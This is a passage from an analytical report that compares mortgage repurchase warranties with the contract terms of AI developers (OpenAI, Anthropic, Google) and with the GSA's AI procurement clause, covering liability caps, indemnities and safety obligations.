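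FHFA-OIG's *Follow-up on Freddie Mac's Loan Repurchase Process* (2012) found that managers had also chosen not to return many loans that did break a promise, partly to stay on good terms with lenders. Between 2005 and July 2010, Freddie Mac reviewed 250,833 foreclosed loans and demanded repurchase of 59,514, or 24% of those reviewed. By September 2010 it had received payment on 35,569, or 14% of those reviewed. After the first evaluation, Freddie Mac began reviewing many more of the later defaults, and the follow-up estimated that this would recover an extra $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion. Even the low end of that forecast exceeds the whole Bank of America settlement.

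So a buyer with strong contracts and its own reviewers chose to lower q to protect a business relationship. A cloud company that earns money by reselling a developer's model would have a similar reason to overlook broken safety promises.

### Late claims and tighter credit

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac finished making claims on pre-2009 loans only at the end of 2013, and McCoy and Wachter report that they did so at the insistence of FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco. A loan officer who ignored an invented income in 2006 could have left the industry by then. The company that paid might not have made the loan. Bank of America bought Countrywide in 2008, when Countrywide was close to failure, so Bank of America's shareholders paid for promises Countrywide had broken.

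The claims did affect lenders that were still in business. Large banks began to refuse borrowers who met the standards of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against default. FHA-insured loans carried an extra risk for lenders, because the Justice Department argued that knowingly submitting a seriously defective loan for insurance was making a false claim on the government. The penalty for a false claim is three times the damages plus $5,000 to $11,000 per claim.

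Research that McCoy and Wachter cite suggests that lenders would have made 5.2 million more home loans between 2009 and 2014 if they had kept their 2001 standards. Another study estimated that tighter credit since 2001 had lowered the homeownership rate by 2.3 percentage points. Both figures include the effects of tight credit from every cause, including new regulation and banks' own losses. Researchers found that standards for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tightened as repurchase demands became more likely, but falling house prices could have caused both.

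### Too weak, then too harsh

McCoy and Wachter conclude that warranties made the lending cycle worse. In the boom, they reassured investors without restraining lenders, and after the crash, fear of claims led lenders to turn away sound borrowers. Even careful lenders make small mistakes, such as recording a self-employed borrower as an employee. While house prices rise, nobody cares about these mistakes. After prices fall, a buyer who has lost money will look for any mistake that might justify returning the loan. How much a lender pays therefore depends heavily on house prices, which it doesn't control, as well as on its own care.

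The evidence for the first half of this argument is strong. The second half is only partly right, because the sums lenders paid were not obviously too large for the promises they had broken. Freddie Mac had received payment on only one in seven of the foreclosed loans it reviewed, and had not reviewed hundreds of thousands of others. Private investors recovered only a small part of their losses. Triple damages are a better example of harshness, and McCoy and Wachter would reserve them for knowing fraud. For ordinary repurchase claims, the greater problem was timing, because lenders faced almost no cost while they could still have changed how they lent, and then faced several years' worth of claims at once.

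McCoy and Wachter's main remedy is to make lenders save for claims during good times. Suppose a lender sells $10 billion of loans a year. In a boom, repurchases cost it $5 million a year, but if house prices later fall, each boom year's loans will eventually cost it $80 million. When McCoy and Wachter wrote, banks based their reserves on losses they had already incurred. After five boom years, this lender might have set aside $25 million against $400 million of future claims. Under "dynamic provisioning", it would calculate its reserves during the boom as if a downturn had begun, so it would set aside $80 million a year and have $400 million when the claims arrived.

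This would raise s, because lenders would have the money to pay claims. It would also reduce a lender's profits in the year it sold the loans, while the people who approved them still worked there. But it would make lenders more careful only if careless ones had to set aside more. If every lender had to set aside 0.8% of its sales, buyers could count on payment, but a lender would gain nothing by checking incomes properly.

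McCoy and Wachter acknowledge that the plan would be useless unless it covered every lender, because risky lenders outside it would gain market share. American banking regulators have no power to set capital requirements for independent nonbank lenders, which had taken much of the market that banks gave up. Investors could demand reserves themselves, but McCoy and Wachter doubt they would in a boom. An accounting standard due to take effect in 2019 was a partial step. It requires both banks and nonbanks to record expected losses on a loan as soon as they make it.

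### Faster checks and a deadline

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac changed their own repurchase rules at FHFA's direction. For loans sold from January 2013, a lender is protected from many repurchase demands once the borrower has made 36 consecutive monthly payments on time, according to Dodd Frank Update. Some of the lender's promises, including those about fraud, last for the life of the loan. In 2023 the two companies made it easier for loans to qualify for this protection if the borrower had paused payments during the pandemic, ACES Quality (2023) reported. Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025) still includes the basic arrangement.

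The deadline lets lenders know when their exposure ends, but it has the same weakness as Freddie Mac's old two-year rule. If a lender miscalculates a borrower's income and the borrower pays for three years, then defaults in the fourth, the buyer bears the loss unless it found the mistake earlier.

The two companies therefore have to check loans sooner. Timothy Lee, a former policy adviser at FHFA, wrote in American Banker's *All Federal Mortgage Lenders Should Follow New GSE Quality Controls* that the companies used to check a small sample of loans long after buying them, but then started programmes to find flawed loans within weeks. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* also gives lenders 30 days to report breaches they discover themselves.

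Early checks should improve deterrence. At the 10% interest rate used earlier, cutting the delay before payment from four years to six months raises the present cost of a $1 penalty from 67 cents to 95 cents. A lender that learns of a mistake within weeks can also correct it before repeating it in thousands more loans. The buyer finds the breach whether house prices are rising or falling, so enforcement depends less on the housing cycle.

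In 2016 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also agreed to let a neutral arbitrator settle repurchase disputes. McCoy and Wachter recommend the same for private-label deals, along with standard terms. They would also excuse a seller that could not have discovered a problem through reasonable investigation. This would be fairer to a seller deceived by a skilled forger, but the buyer would again have to argue about what the seller should have noticed.

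Private-label contracts remained inconsistent. Clifford Rossi of the University of Maryland warned in American Banker that the loans in the few deals after the crisis were so good that investors were overlooking how the contracts would settle disputes. He expected another wave of put-backs after the next boom and bust. If he is right, investors pay least attention to enforcement terms when they could most easily negotiate better ones.

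### Fees instead of buybacks

Freddie Mac's repurchase demands reached another peak in 2023, according to its *Reducing Risk and Costs While Advancing Efficiency* (2026). Repurchase was then its main remedy for any loan with a significant defect, even if the borrower was paying on time. This had become expensive for lenders because mortgage rates had risen from about 3% in 2021 to about 7%. Suppose a lender had to buy back a new $375,000 loan at 3% that the borrower would pay off after ten years. Investors who could earn 7% elsewhere would pay only about $278,000 for it, so the lender would lose about $97,000. The size of the penalty depended on interest rates, as it had depended on house prices after the crash, and not on how serious the lender's mistake was.

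Freddie Mac now lets lenders pay a fee instead of repurchasing loans. Under its *Performing Loan Repurchase Alternative Pilot Overview* (2026), it checks a sample of each large lender's loans every quarter and bases the fee on the share with significant defects. In Freddie Mac's example, a lender sells 10,000 loans in a quarter, and $3.735 billion of that lending counts towards the fee. Reviewers find significant defects in nine of the 250 loans they check, or 3.6%. The table applies every fee band to that lender.

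| Share of sampled loans with defects | Fee, as a share of loans sold | Quarterly fee in the example | Fee per loan sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | None | $0 | $0 |
| Over 2%, up to 5% | 0.0025% | $93,375 | $9 |
| Over 5%, up to 8% | 0.0075% | $280,125 | $28 |
| Over 8%, up to 10% | 0.01% | $373,500 | $37 |
| Over 10% | 0.015% | $560,250 | $56 |

This design avoids much of the difficulty that private investors faced. The parties agree in advance that a sample will represent all the loans, so nobody has to identify every defective loan, and Freddie Mac doesn't have to wait for defaults. But a lender with nine defects in a sample of 250 loans could have a true defect rate anywhere from about 2% to 7%, so chance alone might put it in a different band next quarter.

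The fees are too small to justify much extra checking. The lender in the example would save about $9 per loan by cutting its defect rate to 2%, and even a lender in the worst band would save only $56. Lenders still have a reason to check, because they may have to buy back a defective loan if the borrower falls behind before the 36 months are up, or immediately in cases of fraud and certain other defects. Small lenders pay no fee because Freddie Mac checks too few of their loans to estimate a reliable defect rate, according to its *Performing Loan (PL) Repurchase Alternative Pilot FAQ*.

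Lenders have welcomed the change. The president of the Mortgage Bankers Association called it a step towards "eliminating performing loan repurchases", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Freddie Repurchase Pilot Opening To All*. Freddie Mac reported that more than 500 lenders had joined and that their defect rate was 26% lower than that of other lenders. Freddie Mac credits the pilot for the difference, but lenders chose whether to join, and the more careful ones may have been more eager to do so.

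Recent repurchase figures are also hard to interpret. Buybacks from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2025 were the lowest since 2020, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Buybacks*. They fell another 21% in the first quarter of 2026, then rose 19% in the second. Freddie Mac attributed its own first-quarter fall to a software switch that had delayed some repurchases. In the second quarter, its repurchases of loans with no payment problems were 47% lower than a year earlier, according to Freddie Mac (2026). But this count excludes loans that Freddie Mac handled in other ways, such as the fee, so it could fall even if lenders made as many mistakes as before.

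An AI contract could use the same design. A group of hospitals could check an agreed sample of transcripts every quarter and pay less when the error rate was high, without proving what had caused the errors or waiting for a patient to be harmed. To make the developer more careful, though, the reduction would have to exceed the cost of preventing the errors.

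## What AI developers promise in their contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic, in their standard business terms, and Google, in its terms for generative AI, promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims. In those terms, none of the three promises to test its models for danger before releasing them, or offers anything like a lower price when the error rate rises. A hospital that wanted such a price reduction would have to negotiate for it.

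### The standard terms

The table compares the terms for a business that buys access to a model online. Most of the OpenAI column comes from the Services Agreement that OpenAI introduced on 31 May 2025 (forum post, *New OpenAI Services Agreement*). A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the liability cap, the intellectual property indemnity and the right to leave after a serious cut in the service, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms. The conditions on the indemnity come from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

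Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. The Google Cloud column shows the July 2026 service terms, except for the general liability cap, which the contract-checking site SaaSGuard (2026) quoted in May.

| Subject | OpenAI (May 2025, unless dated) | Anthropic (June 2025) | Google Cloud (July 2026, unless dated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None | None in the generative AI terms |
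| Warranty of safety practice | None for model safety; OpenAI will follow its listed security measures | None; each side will obey the laws that apply to it | None in the generative AI terms |
| Disclaimers | Otherwise "as is"; no promise of accurate output | "As is"; no promise of accurate, complete or error-free output | Output may be inaccurate or offensive |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Twelve months' fees, except for indemnities | Twelve months' fees, or $5,000 for free services (May 2026); at most $25,000 for previews |
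| Indemnity for customers | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output (output terms: November 2026) | Intellectual property claims over the service, its training data and its output | Intellectual property claims over training data and output |
| Main conditions | Safety features left on, output unmodified, no knowing infringement (November 2026) | Output unmodified, no knowing infringement | Filters left on, output unmodified, no knowing infringement |
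| Notice of model changes | Notice of any update that materially reduces what the service can do; the customer then has five business days to decide to leave | None in the terms | Six months before Google withdraws reserved capacity for a model, unless it offers a similar replacement |
| Audit and testing | One copy a year of an outside auditor's security report | None in the terms | The customer may run benchmark tests, but may not let a third party run them |

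Of the terms in the table, OpenAI's documentation warranty comes closest to a promise about safety. The agreement defines documentation as any documentation that OpenAI gives the customer or publishes. A customer might argue that this includes a model's system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. On that reading, OpenAI would break the warranty if the model behaved much worse than its system card described. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" means instructions for using the service. Even if the customer won that argument, the warranty would cover only how the service behaves. The customer would have no claim under it if OpenAI described a test it never ran, as long as the model behaved as described.

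Anthropic gives no such warranty, but it does promise to obey the laws that apply to providing its service. If a law required Anthropic to test for some danger and Anthropic failed to do so, it would also be breaking its contracts with customers. But legislators would have set that safety standard, and buyers would only have gained another way to enforce it.

Customers cannot easily rely on the developers' other public statements about safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic include a clause that limits the agreement to the contract and the documents it incorporates. A commitment in a blog post or a voluntary safety policy is therefore not a promise to the customer unless the contract incorporates it.

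The audit reports concern security, such as whether an outsider could break in and steal customers' data. Anthropic also makes security audits available through a separate compliance site. A hospital could learn from such a report that its transcripts are well protected, but not whether the model garbles drug names. Google's terms would let the hospital run a drug-name benchmark itself, but the wording appears to stop it from hiring a specialist firm to do so. If the hospital published the results, it would have to include enough detail for others to repeat the test, and let Google test and report on the hospital's public products in return.

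### What the software company could recover

Suppose the software company that sells the hospital its transcription tool pays OpenAI $200,000 a year. The tool garbles a drug name, and a court awards a patient $4 million as a result. Under the May 2025 wording, the outcome depends heavily on whom the patient sues.

If the patient sues the software company, the company can recover money from OpenAI only if it shows that OpenAI broke the contract or was otherwise legally at fault. Even then, it could recover at most $200,000 (5% of the award) unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI could also argue that the award is an indirect loss, which the contract generally excludes.

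If the patient sues OpenAI, the software company may have to pay instead. Customers agree to cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to the products they build on its models, and the liability cap doesn't apply to that promise. As the contract is worded, the software company would owe the full $4 million.

Suppose instead that the transcript was accurate but the tool had added a passage copied from a medical textbook, and the publisher won $4 million from the software company. OpenAI would pay all of it if the software company had met the conditions, whereas it would pay at most a twentieth of the cost of a dangerous passage.

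In a small case of warranty dilution, OpenAI has changed some of its terms in its own favour. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November, required customers to cover claims about their products and the input they supplied. By May 2025, customers also had to cover claims about the model's output. The 2023 terms explicitly included training data in OpenAI's own intellectual property indemnity, but the 2025 clause mentions only "the Services". A customer sued over training data would now have to argue that the shorter wording still covers the claim.

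OpenAI caps ordinary claims at a year's fees but makes an exception for gross negligence, so a customer who could prove that OpenAI recklessly ignored a known danger could seek compensation for all their direct losses. Anthropic makes no such exception and applies its cap to negligence claims as far as the law allows.

Customers would also struggle to share the cost of proof, although the ability to share it should be one of their main advantages over mortgage investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration and rule out class actions. Anthropic's terms don't provide for grouping similar claims into batches. OpenAI's terms allow batches of up to 50 claims if at least 25 claimants with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days, so a thousand customers harmed by one defect would need at least 20 batches.

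### How typical these terms are

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software, using data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Stanford's CodeX, a centre for legal technology, published it in March 2025.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Ordinary software vendors |
|---|---|---|
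| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

AI vendors were less than half as likely as other software vendors to promise that their product matched its description. They were about as likely to cap their liability, so the cap is standard in the software industry rather than a response to any special danger from AI. Mack reports that vendors defend the lack of warranties by saying that AI is probabilistic. That is a reason not to promise that every answer will be correct, but it doesn't explain why a vendor couldn't promise a certain error rate or promise to run a test.

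Mack does not disclose how many AI contracts TermScout compared, who the vendors were or how TermScout chose them. The smallest sample that could produce all five different percentages for AI vendors is 24 contracts (with counts of 4, 8, 9, 21 and 22). The real sample may have been larger, but if it was 24, then 17% means four contracts. Even if TermScout chose the contracts at random, the true share could then be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. With that much uncertainty, the gap in documentation warranties is probably still real, but the gap in promises to obey the law might be due to chance.

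The sample also cannot consist mainly of companies like those in the first table, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all indemnify customers against intellectual property claims and only a third of the sampled vendors did. Most of the others were probably smaller companies or deployers, so the figures describe what the hospital is offered better than what the software company is offered. TermScout also has a commercial interest in the subject, because unfair contracts make certification more valuable.

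Neither the survey nor the standard forms show what large customers negotiate. OpenAI's order form, the document a customer signs to buy the service, overrides the rest of the agreement, so a buyer with enough bargaining power could write a safety warranty into it. Later changes to OpenAI's standard terms generally do not affect an order form both sides have already signed. Outsiders would rarely hear of a negotiated warranty, because each side agrees not to speak publicly about the agreement without the other's permission. One version of the agreement that OpenAI offers American government buyers is public. Under that version, material changes to OpenAI's policies bind the buyer only if the buyer accepts them.

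### The copyright indemnity

Developers began to take on their customers' copyright risk in 2023. Companies worried that a model might reproduce protected text or images and that the copyright owner would sue whoever used the material. Justia's *Google Provides Two-Part Indemnity for Generative AI* explains that infringement can lead to massive damages and harm a company's reputation. Google announced its indemnity in October and presented it as "the assurance you need" to use generative AI in business, according to *Google Cloud Legal Protection* (2023).

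By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all announced similar protection against copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's cover began on 1 January 2024 for customers who bought from it directly. Customers who used its models through Amazon's cloud would get it shortly afterwards, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

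This supports the first half of the hypothesis. Customers faced a legal risk and cared about it when choosing a supplier, and developers responded with a promise backed by money. The promise became standard in only a few months.

The promise has conditions. OpenAI will not pay if any of these applies:

- the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- the customer switched off, ignored or did not use the relevant safety, filtering or citation features;
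- somebody modified the output or combined it with products from another company;
- the customer had no right to use the input or the files with which it adapted the model;
- the claim concerns a trademark that the customer used in trade;
- the output came from a third party's product.

Google has similar exclusions and adds one for customers who keep using the output after the copyright owner has complained. Google also covers only paid services on a published list. In April 2026 the list included generally available versions of its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models, according to Google Cloud (2026). When the coverage began in 2023, the list left out Bard, Google's best-known AI product at the time.

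The exclusion for combined products could matter a great deal to deployers, because their business is combining models with other software. Anthropic's version applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. The software company would probably keep its cover if the model alone had copied the textbook, but lose some or all of it if the company's own database had supplied the passage.

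Developers probably found this risk easier to accept than the risk of a medical error. They largely control how the model is trained, and they would have to defend that training in court even if they indemnified no one. The indemnity also lets them run their customers' defence, so they can make the same argument in every case. A medical error, by contrast, can depend on the hospital's microphones, its instructions to the model and whether a doctor read the note.

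By the deterrence formula, the copyright indemnity is a much stronger deterrent than an ordinary warranty. The customer doesn't need to detect a breach, because the copyright owner does that by suing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't cap the indemnity, so what they pay rises with the loss.

It is much less clear that the indemnity changed how developers train their models. No public evidence shows that it did. Copyright owners can sue developers directly over the same training data, so developers had most of their reason to be careful before they promised customers anything, and any effect of the indemnity would be hard to isolate. According to Justia, Google said its training-data cover had always existed and the 2023 announcement only made it explicit. If so, the announcement could not have changed Google's incentives over training data, though it may have reassured customers.

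The indemnity's conditions suggest that developers have concentrated on what their models output. A filter that blocks copied passages reduces the number of claims without changing the training data, and the indemnity gives customers a strong reason to leave the filter on. The filter is a real precaution, but customers are partly responsible for keeping it in place.

Buyers also cannot use the indemnity to tell careful developers from careless ones. Shutterstock, whose business is licensing images, offered one, and so did companies that had trained models on large amounts of material from the open web. A buyer therefore could not infer from the indemnity that a developer had permission to use its training material.

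### Safety duties for the customer

The contracts contain many safety duties, but most fall on the customer. Each developer has a usage policy, a list of things that customers may not do with its models. The contract makes the policy binding, and customers must also stop their own users from breaking it.

Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether the output suits their purpose and when a human should review it. Customers must also warn their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Google makes them solely responsible for how they use or change its safety filters.

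Some of the customers' duties cover whole fields of work. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness, and users of its healthcare version must always verify its output. Google bars customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes but allows administrative tasks. A tool that turns a doctor's speech into a patient's record might count as either. If it counts as clinical, the hospital's ordinary use of it would break Google's terms, and the hospital would have a weak claim that the model was unfit for medicine.

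Customers take on even more responsibility when they use AI agents. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions the agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Google's terms are similar, but they also state that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so Google's indemnity for generated output does not cover them. Google Cloud first added terms for agents in April 2025. In October 2026, Google extended its list of forbidden uses and the related indemnity clause to cover agents, according to ConductAtlas.

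A developer can enforce these duties far more easily than a customer can enforce a warranty. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer or one of its users has broken the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. A customer with a complaint against Anthropic must give notice and try for 45 days to settle before going to arbitration. OpenAI's settlement period is 60 days.

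As buyers of mortgages, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an advantage over lenders because they could stop buying loans without first proving a breach in court. In AI the seller has that advantage, although a customer who has not committed to a minimum purchase can at least stop buying.

Usage policies are useful for safety because they give the developer a way to stop a fraudster from using its model to write convincing emails. They can therefore protect people outside the contract whom no customer would pay to protect. But they make customers rather than developers more careful.

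### Passing terms down the chain

Deployers often pass the developer's terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records a clause from three software contracts that binds the software company's customers to Anthropic's current commercial terms and repeats Anthropic's warning that output may be false. It has the form of a flow-down clause, but it passes duties and disclaimers, rather than safety warranties, to a customer such as a hospital.

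A software company could hold a copyright indemnity from its AI developer and still give the hospital none. In its December 2024 terms, the software company IPsoft excludes infringement by AI output from the claims it will cover for customers. It also disclaims any testing or verification of the output. Such terms may partly explain why only a third of the vendors in TermScout's data offered a copyright indemnity.

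The hospital could enforce the developer's promises itself if the software company assigned them to it, as one mortgage buyer did for the trust that would hold its loans. But the standard terms largely rule this out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a customer freely transfer its rights, and OpenAI's terms also bar claims by anyone outside the contract.

A customer that buys through a cloud company can still have a direct contract with the developer. In March 2024, businesses that used Anthropic's model Claude through Google's cloud still signed a contract with Anthropic (2024). Google also keeps a direct agreement with the customer for some sales of its own services through resellers. However, the customer must collect any refund or service credit from the reseller, and Google will not pay damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event.

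### An early test of the hypothesis

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, some people argued that the Act should regulate only companies at the end of the supply chain, because their demands would then push developers to provide safety information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) checked this argument against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI developers.

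All five companies supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. At least four limited their liability to the price paid or to $200 or less. Anthropic went furthest and required business customers to cover it against essentially any claim connected with their access to its models, even if they had followed its rules. The institute concluded that developers did not volunteer the assurances the argument required, and that small companies would probably lack the power to negotiate for them.

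The evidence was weaker than that conclusion suggests. The AI Act did not yet bind any deployer, so deployers had little regulatory pressure to pass on to developers. The institute also read standard forms rather than negotiated contracts. For OpenAI, it used the general terms of use, but the business terms OpenAI issued three weeks later included the documentation warranty.

Three years later, customers have somewhat better terms. Anthropic now asks them to cover only claims about their own input or about forbidden uses, and in return it covers them against intellectual property claims. OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability at a year's fees, which for a large customer is far more than $200. But neither company promises accurate output or has added a warranty about safety testing, so the institute's central finding still holds for standard terms.

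The improvements also follow competition for customers more closely than regulation of deployers. The copyright indemnities came before the AI Act became law, and they covered a risk that customers could already imagine being sued over. Buyers may demand more as regulators begin to enforce safety rules against them. Developers could meet those demands quickly, but they could also weaken their standard terms quickly. Google Cloud updated its generative AI terms ten times between August 2023 and September 2024.

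### Models that come with no warranty

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. The buyer often pays the developer nothing and signs nothing, so its only agreement with the developer is the licence. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence, the developer supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and excludes nearly all liability. Even a developer that accepted liability up to twelve months' fees would owe nothing to a customer who had paid no fees.

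Such a buyer has little to bargain with, because it has no payments to withhold. It can offer to pay the developer for a separate support contract that includes warranties, or it can seek a warranty from someone else. The Apache licence allows anyone who passes the model on to sell a warranty, as long as they take sole responsibility for it. A hospital could therefore ask the software company to promise a maximum error rate whichever model it uses. The software company would then have a reason to choose a safer model, because it would bear the risk without any claim against the developer. The developer would be affected only if it lost users.

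Cloud companies that host open-weight models do not necessarily offer the protection that the models' developers leave out. Google disclaims all liability for models that it offers under an open-source licence or another company's terms, and its indemnities do not apply to them. Its definition of covered models also excludes those that Google itself trained and released openly. Two models on the same cloud platform can therefore come with very different protection, and a deployer that switches to the cheaper one may lose its copyright cover without noticing.

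In exchange, the buyer of an open-weight model gets control over the copy it runs. The developer cannot cut off access to that copy. The buyer can keep one version for as long as it likes, so no update can garble its drug names. If its own changes cause trouble, it can return to the original. It can also hire any testing firm. If the developer has published a score on a public safety test, the buyer can repeat the test on exactly the same model.

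All of this helps much more with facts that a buyer can observe by running the model than with facts about how the developer made it, such as whether the developer had permission to use its training data or looked for dangerous abilities before release. For the latter, a buyer still has to rely on what the developer says. Under a standard open licence, the developer is not liable to the buyer if those statements are wrong, unless the law outside the contract provides a claim.

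## Governments, banks and other buyers that set the terms

Some buyers do not have to accept a developer's standard contract. The US government writes its own AI terms, and European law bars banks from outsourcing important work unless the contract includes certain protections. If buyers can impose requirements through the supply chain on the company that trained the model, these buyers should be the first to do so.

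### The American government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services, including a large catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, for these contracts. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the clause would override any conflicting term in the standard contract of the contractor or of the company whose model the contractor used. The contractor is whoever signs with the government, which could be the developer, a reseller or a software company that builds on someone else's model.

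Contractors objected, and GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, GSA published a rewritten version for comment in a formal notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The table compares the two versions. The June column draws on three law firms' accounts: Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026); Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026); and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

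| Subject | March draft | June proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | The contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | The contractor must pass set terms to four kinds of company, including the model's developer, or obtain their attestations |
| Naming the models used | Within 30 days of the award | Within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date |
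| Documentation | Existing documents that show compliance, including system cards and methods of testing for bias | A similar duty, but the contractor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| A change that weakens safeguards or performance | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | The same, plus immediate notice of emergency changes |
| Replacing a model | Reasonable effort to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | 30 days' notice, with both models available for a minimum evaluation period |
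| Decommissioning costs | The contractor pays reasonable costs if the government terminates over the "unbiased AI principles" | The same, up to a percentage of the contract's value that the contracting officer fills in |
| Right to cure | None | The contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after specific written notice |

The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 executive order that bars agencies from buying politically slanted models. In the March draft, the principles required a model's answers to be truthful, politically neutral and explicit about uncertainty.

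#### Flow-down

Suppose a veterans' hospital buys the medical transcription tool from earlier sections through GSA. Under the March draft, the software company would have been responsible to the government for what the cloud company and the developer did. The draft did not require the software company to put the same terms in its contracts with them, but it would have been reckless not to try. Crowell & Moring expected contractors to renegotiate with their AI vendors (*AI for Government*, 2026). A small software company would have had to ask a much larger developer for promises that the developer's standard terms leave out, and would have carried the risk itself if the developer refused.

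In its June proposal, GSA wrote separate flow-down clauses for companies that train a model, host it, adapt it or deliver the finished product. The developer's clauses would have set the same duties in every contract, so the software company could have negotiated only whether the developer signed.

A contractor could instead collect attestations, which are written statements from its suppliers that they had met the requirements. An attestation is easier to get than a contract term, but it might carry more legal risk for the supplier than it seems to. Even a supplier that never dealt with the government can face the triple damages that mortgage lenders faced for false claims on the government, and these are a stronger deterrent than a capped warranty. A supplier can be liable if it knew its statement was false, recklessly disregarded the truth or deliberately avoided finding it out, but not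 if it made an honest mistake.

#### Documentation and the trade-secret exception

The March draft called for "existing commercial documentation", so a developer that had never tested its model for dangerous medical advice would have had no test results to hand over and no duty to run the test. The testing documents that the draft named concerned political bias. The closest it came to a warranty about safety processes was a promise of continuous improvement in detecting problems, including illegal or prohibited content. Venable found the same promise in the June version.

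The government loses little from the exception for source code and model weights, because an agency can judge a transcription tool without seeing either. "Trade secrets" is a wider category, and a developer could argue that it covers records of how it tests its models and what it found. A buyer would need those records to prove that the developer had skipped a promised test.

#### Change notices

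The seven-day deadline starts when somebody identifies the change, so it might never start for a contractor that does not test the model after each update. A careful contractor will have more to report than a careless one. Any promise limited to what the seller knows has the same problem.

GSA reduced the problem by keeping a right to test for itself. Both drafts let the government run its own automated tests on the working system, for safety among other things, without revealing them, so the developer could not train its model to pass them. Most buyers of AI have nothing like this power, which resembles Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's ability to have staff reviewers look for bad loans without asking the lender's permission.

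Contractors worried about the same secrecy. ACT (2026), a trade group, complained that hidden tests, together with liability for decommissioning costs, left companies open to arbitrary termination. The June proposal partly addressed this by requiring the government to explain in confidence why it was terminating a contract, so that the contractor could fix the fault.

#### Decommissioning costs, the cap and the right to cure

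Decommissioning costs are what an agency spends to remove one system so it can switch to another. They do not include harm to a patient because the tool garbled a drug name. Under both drafts, the contractor owed these costs only if the government terminated the contract for noncompliance with the unbiased AI principles. If the contractor hid a drop in safety but kept the model politically neutral, the government would have had to rely on ordinary contract remedies.

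The right to cure means a contractor faces almost no penalty for a first breach, since it can wait until the government complains and then fix the problem. But a supplier can often repair a fault in a model, unlike a forged payslip in a mortgage file. A government that wants a working transcription tool may gain more from a quick repair than from a payment, if nobody has been hurt in the meantime.

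### The version now in force

GSA issued the final wording of its AI contract clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency use a clause before completing formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

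The final version doesn't reach as far up the supply chain as the June one. GSA deleted the definitions of "LLM Developer" and the three other roles. Wiley explains that the terms now flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but the clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data. If OpenAI runs the transcription model on its own servers, it handles the hospital's recordings, so the terms apply to it. If the model runs entirely on a cloud company's servers and the developer never sees a recording, the clause appears not to cover the developer, even though a fault in the model would garble the same drug names.

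That follows from what industry had asked for. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that more than 75 comments arrived over the summer. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data rather than depend on who developed the model. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, considered flow-down to the developers of open-weight models unworkable.

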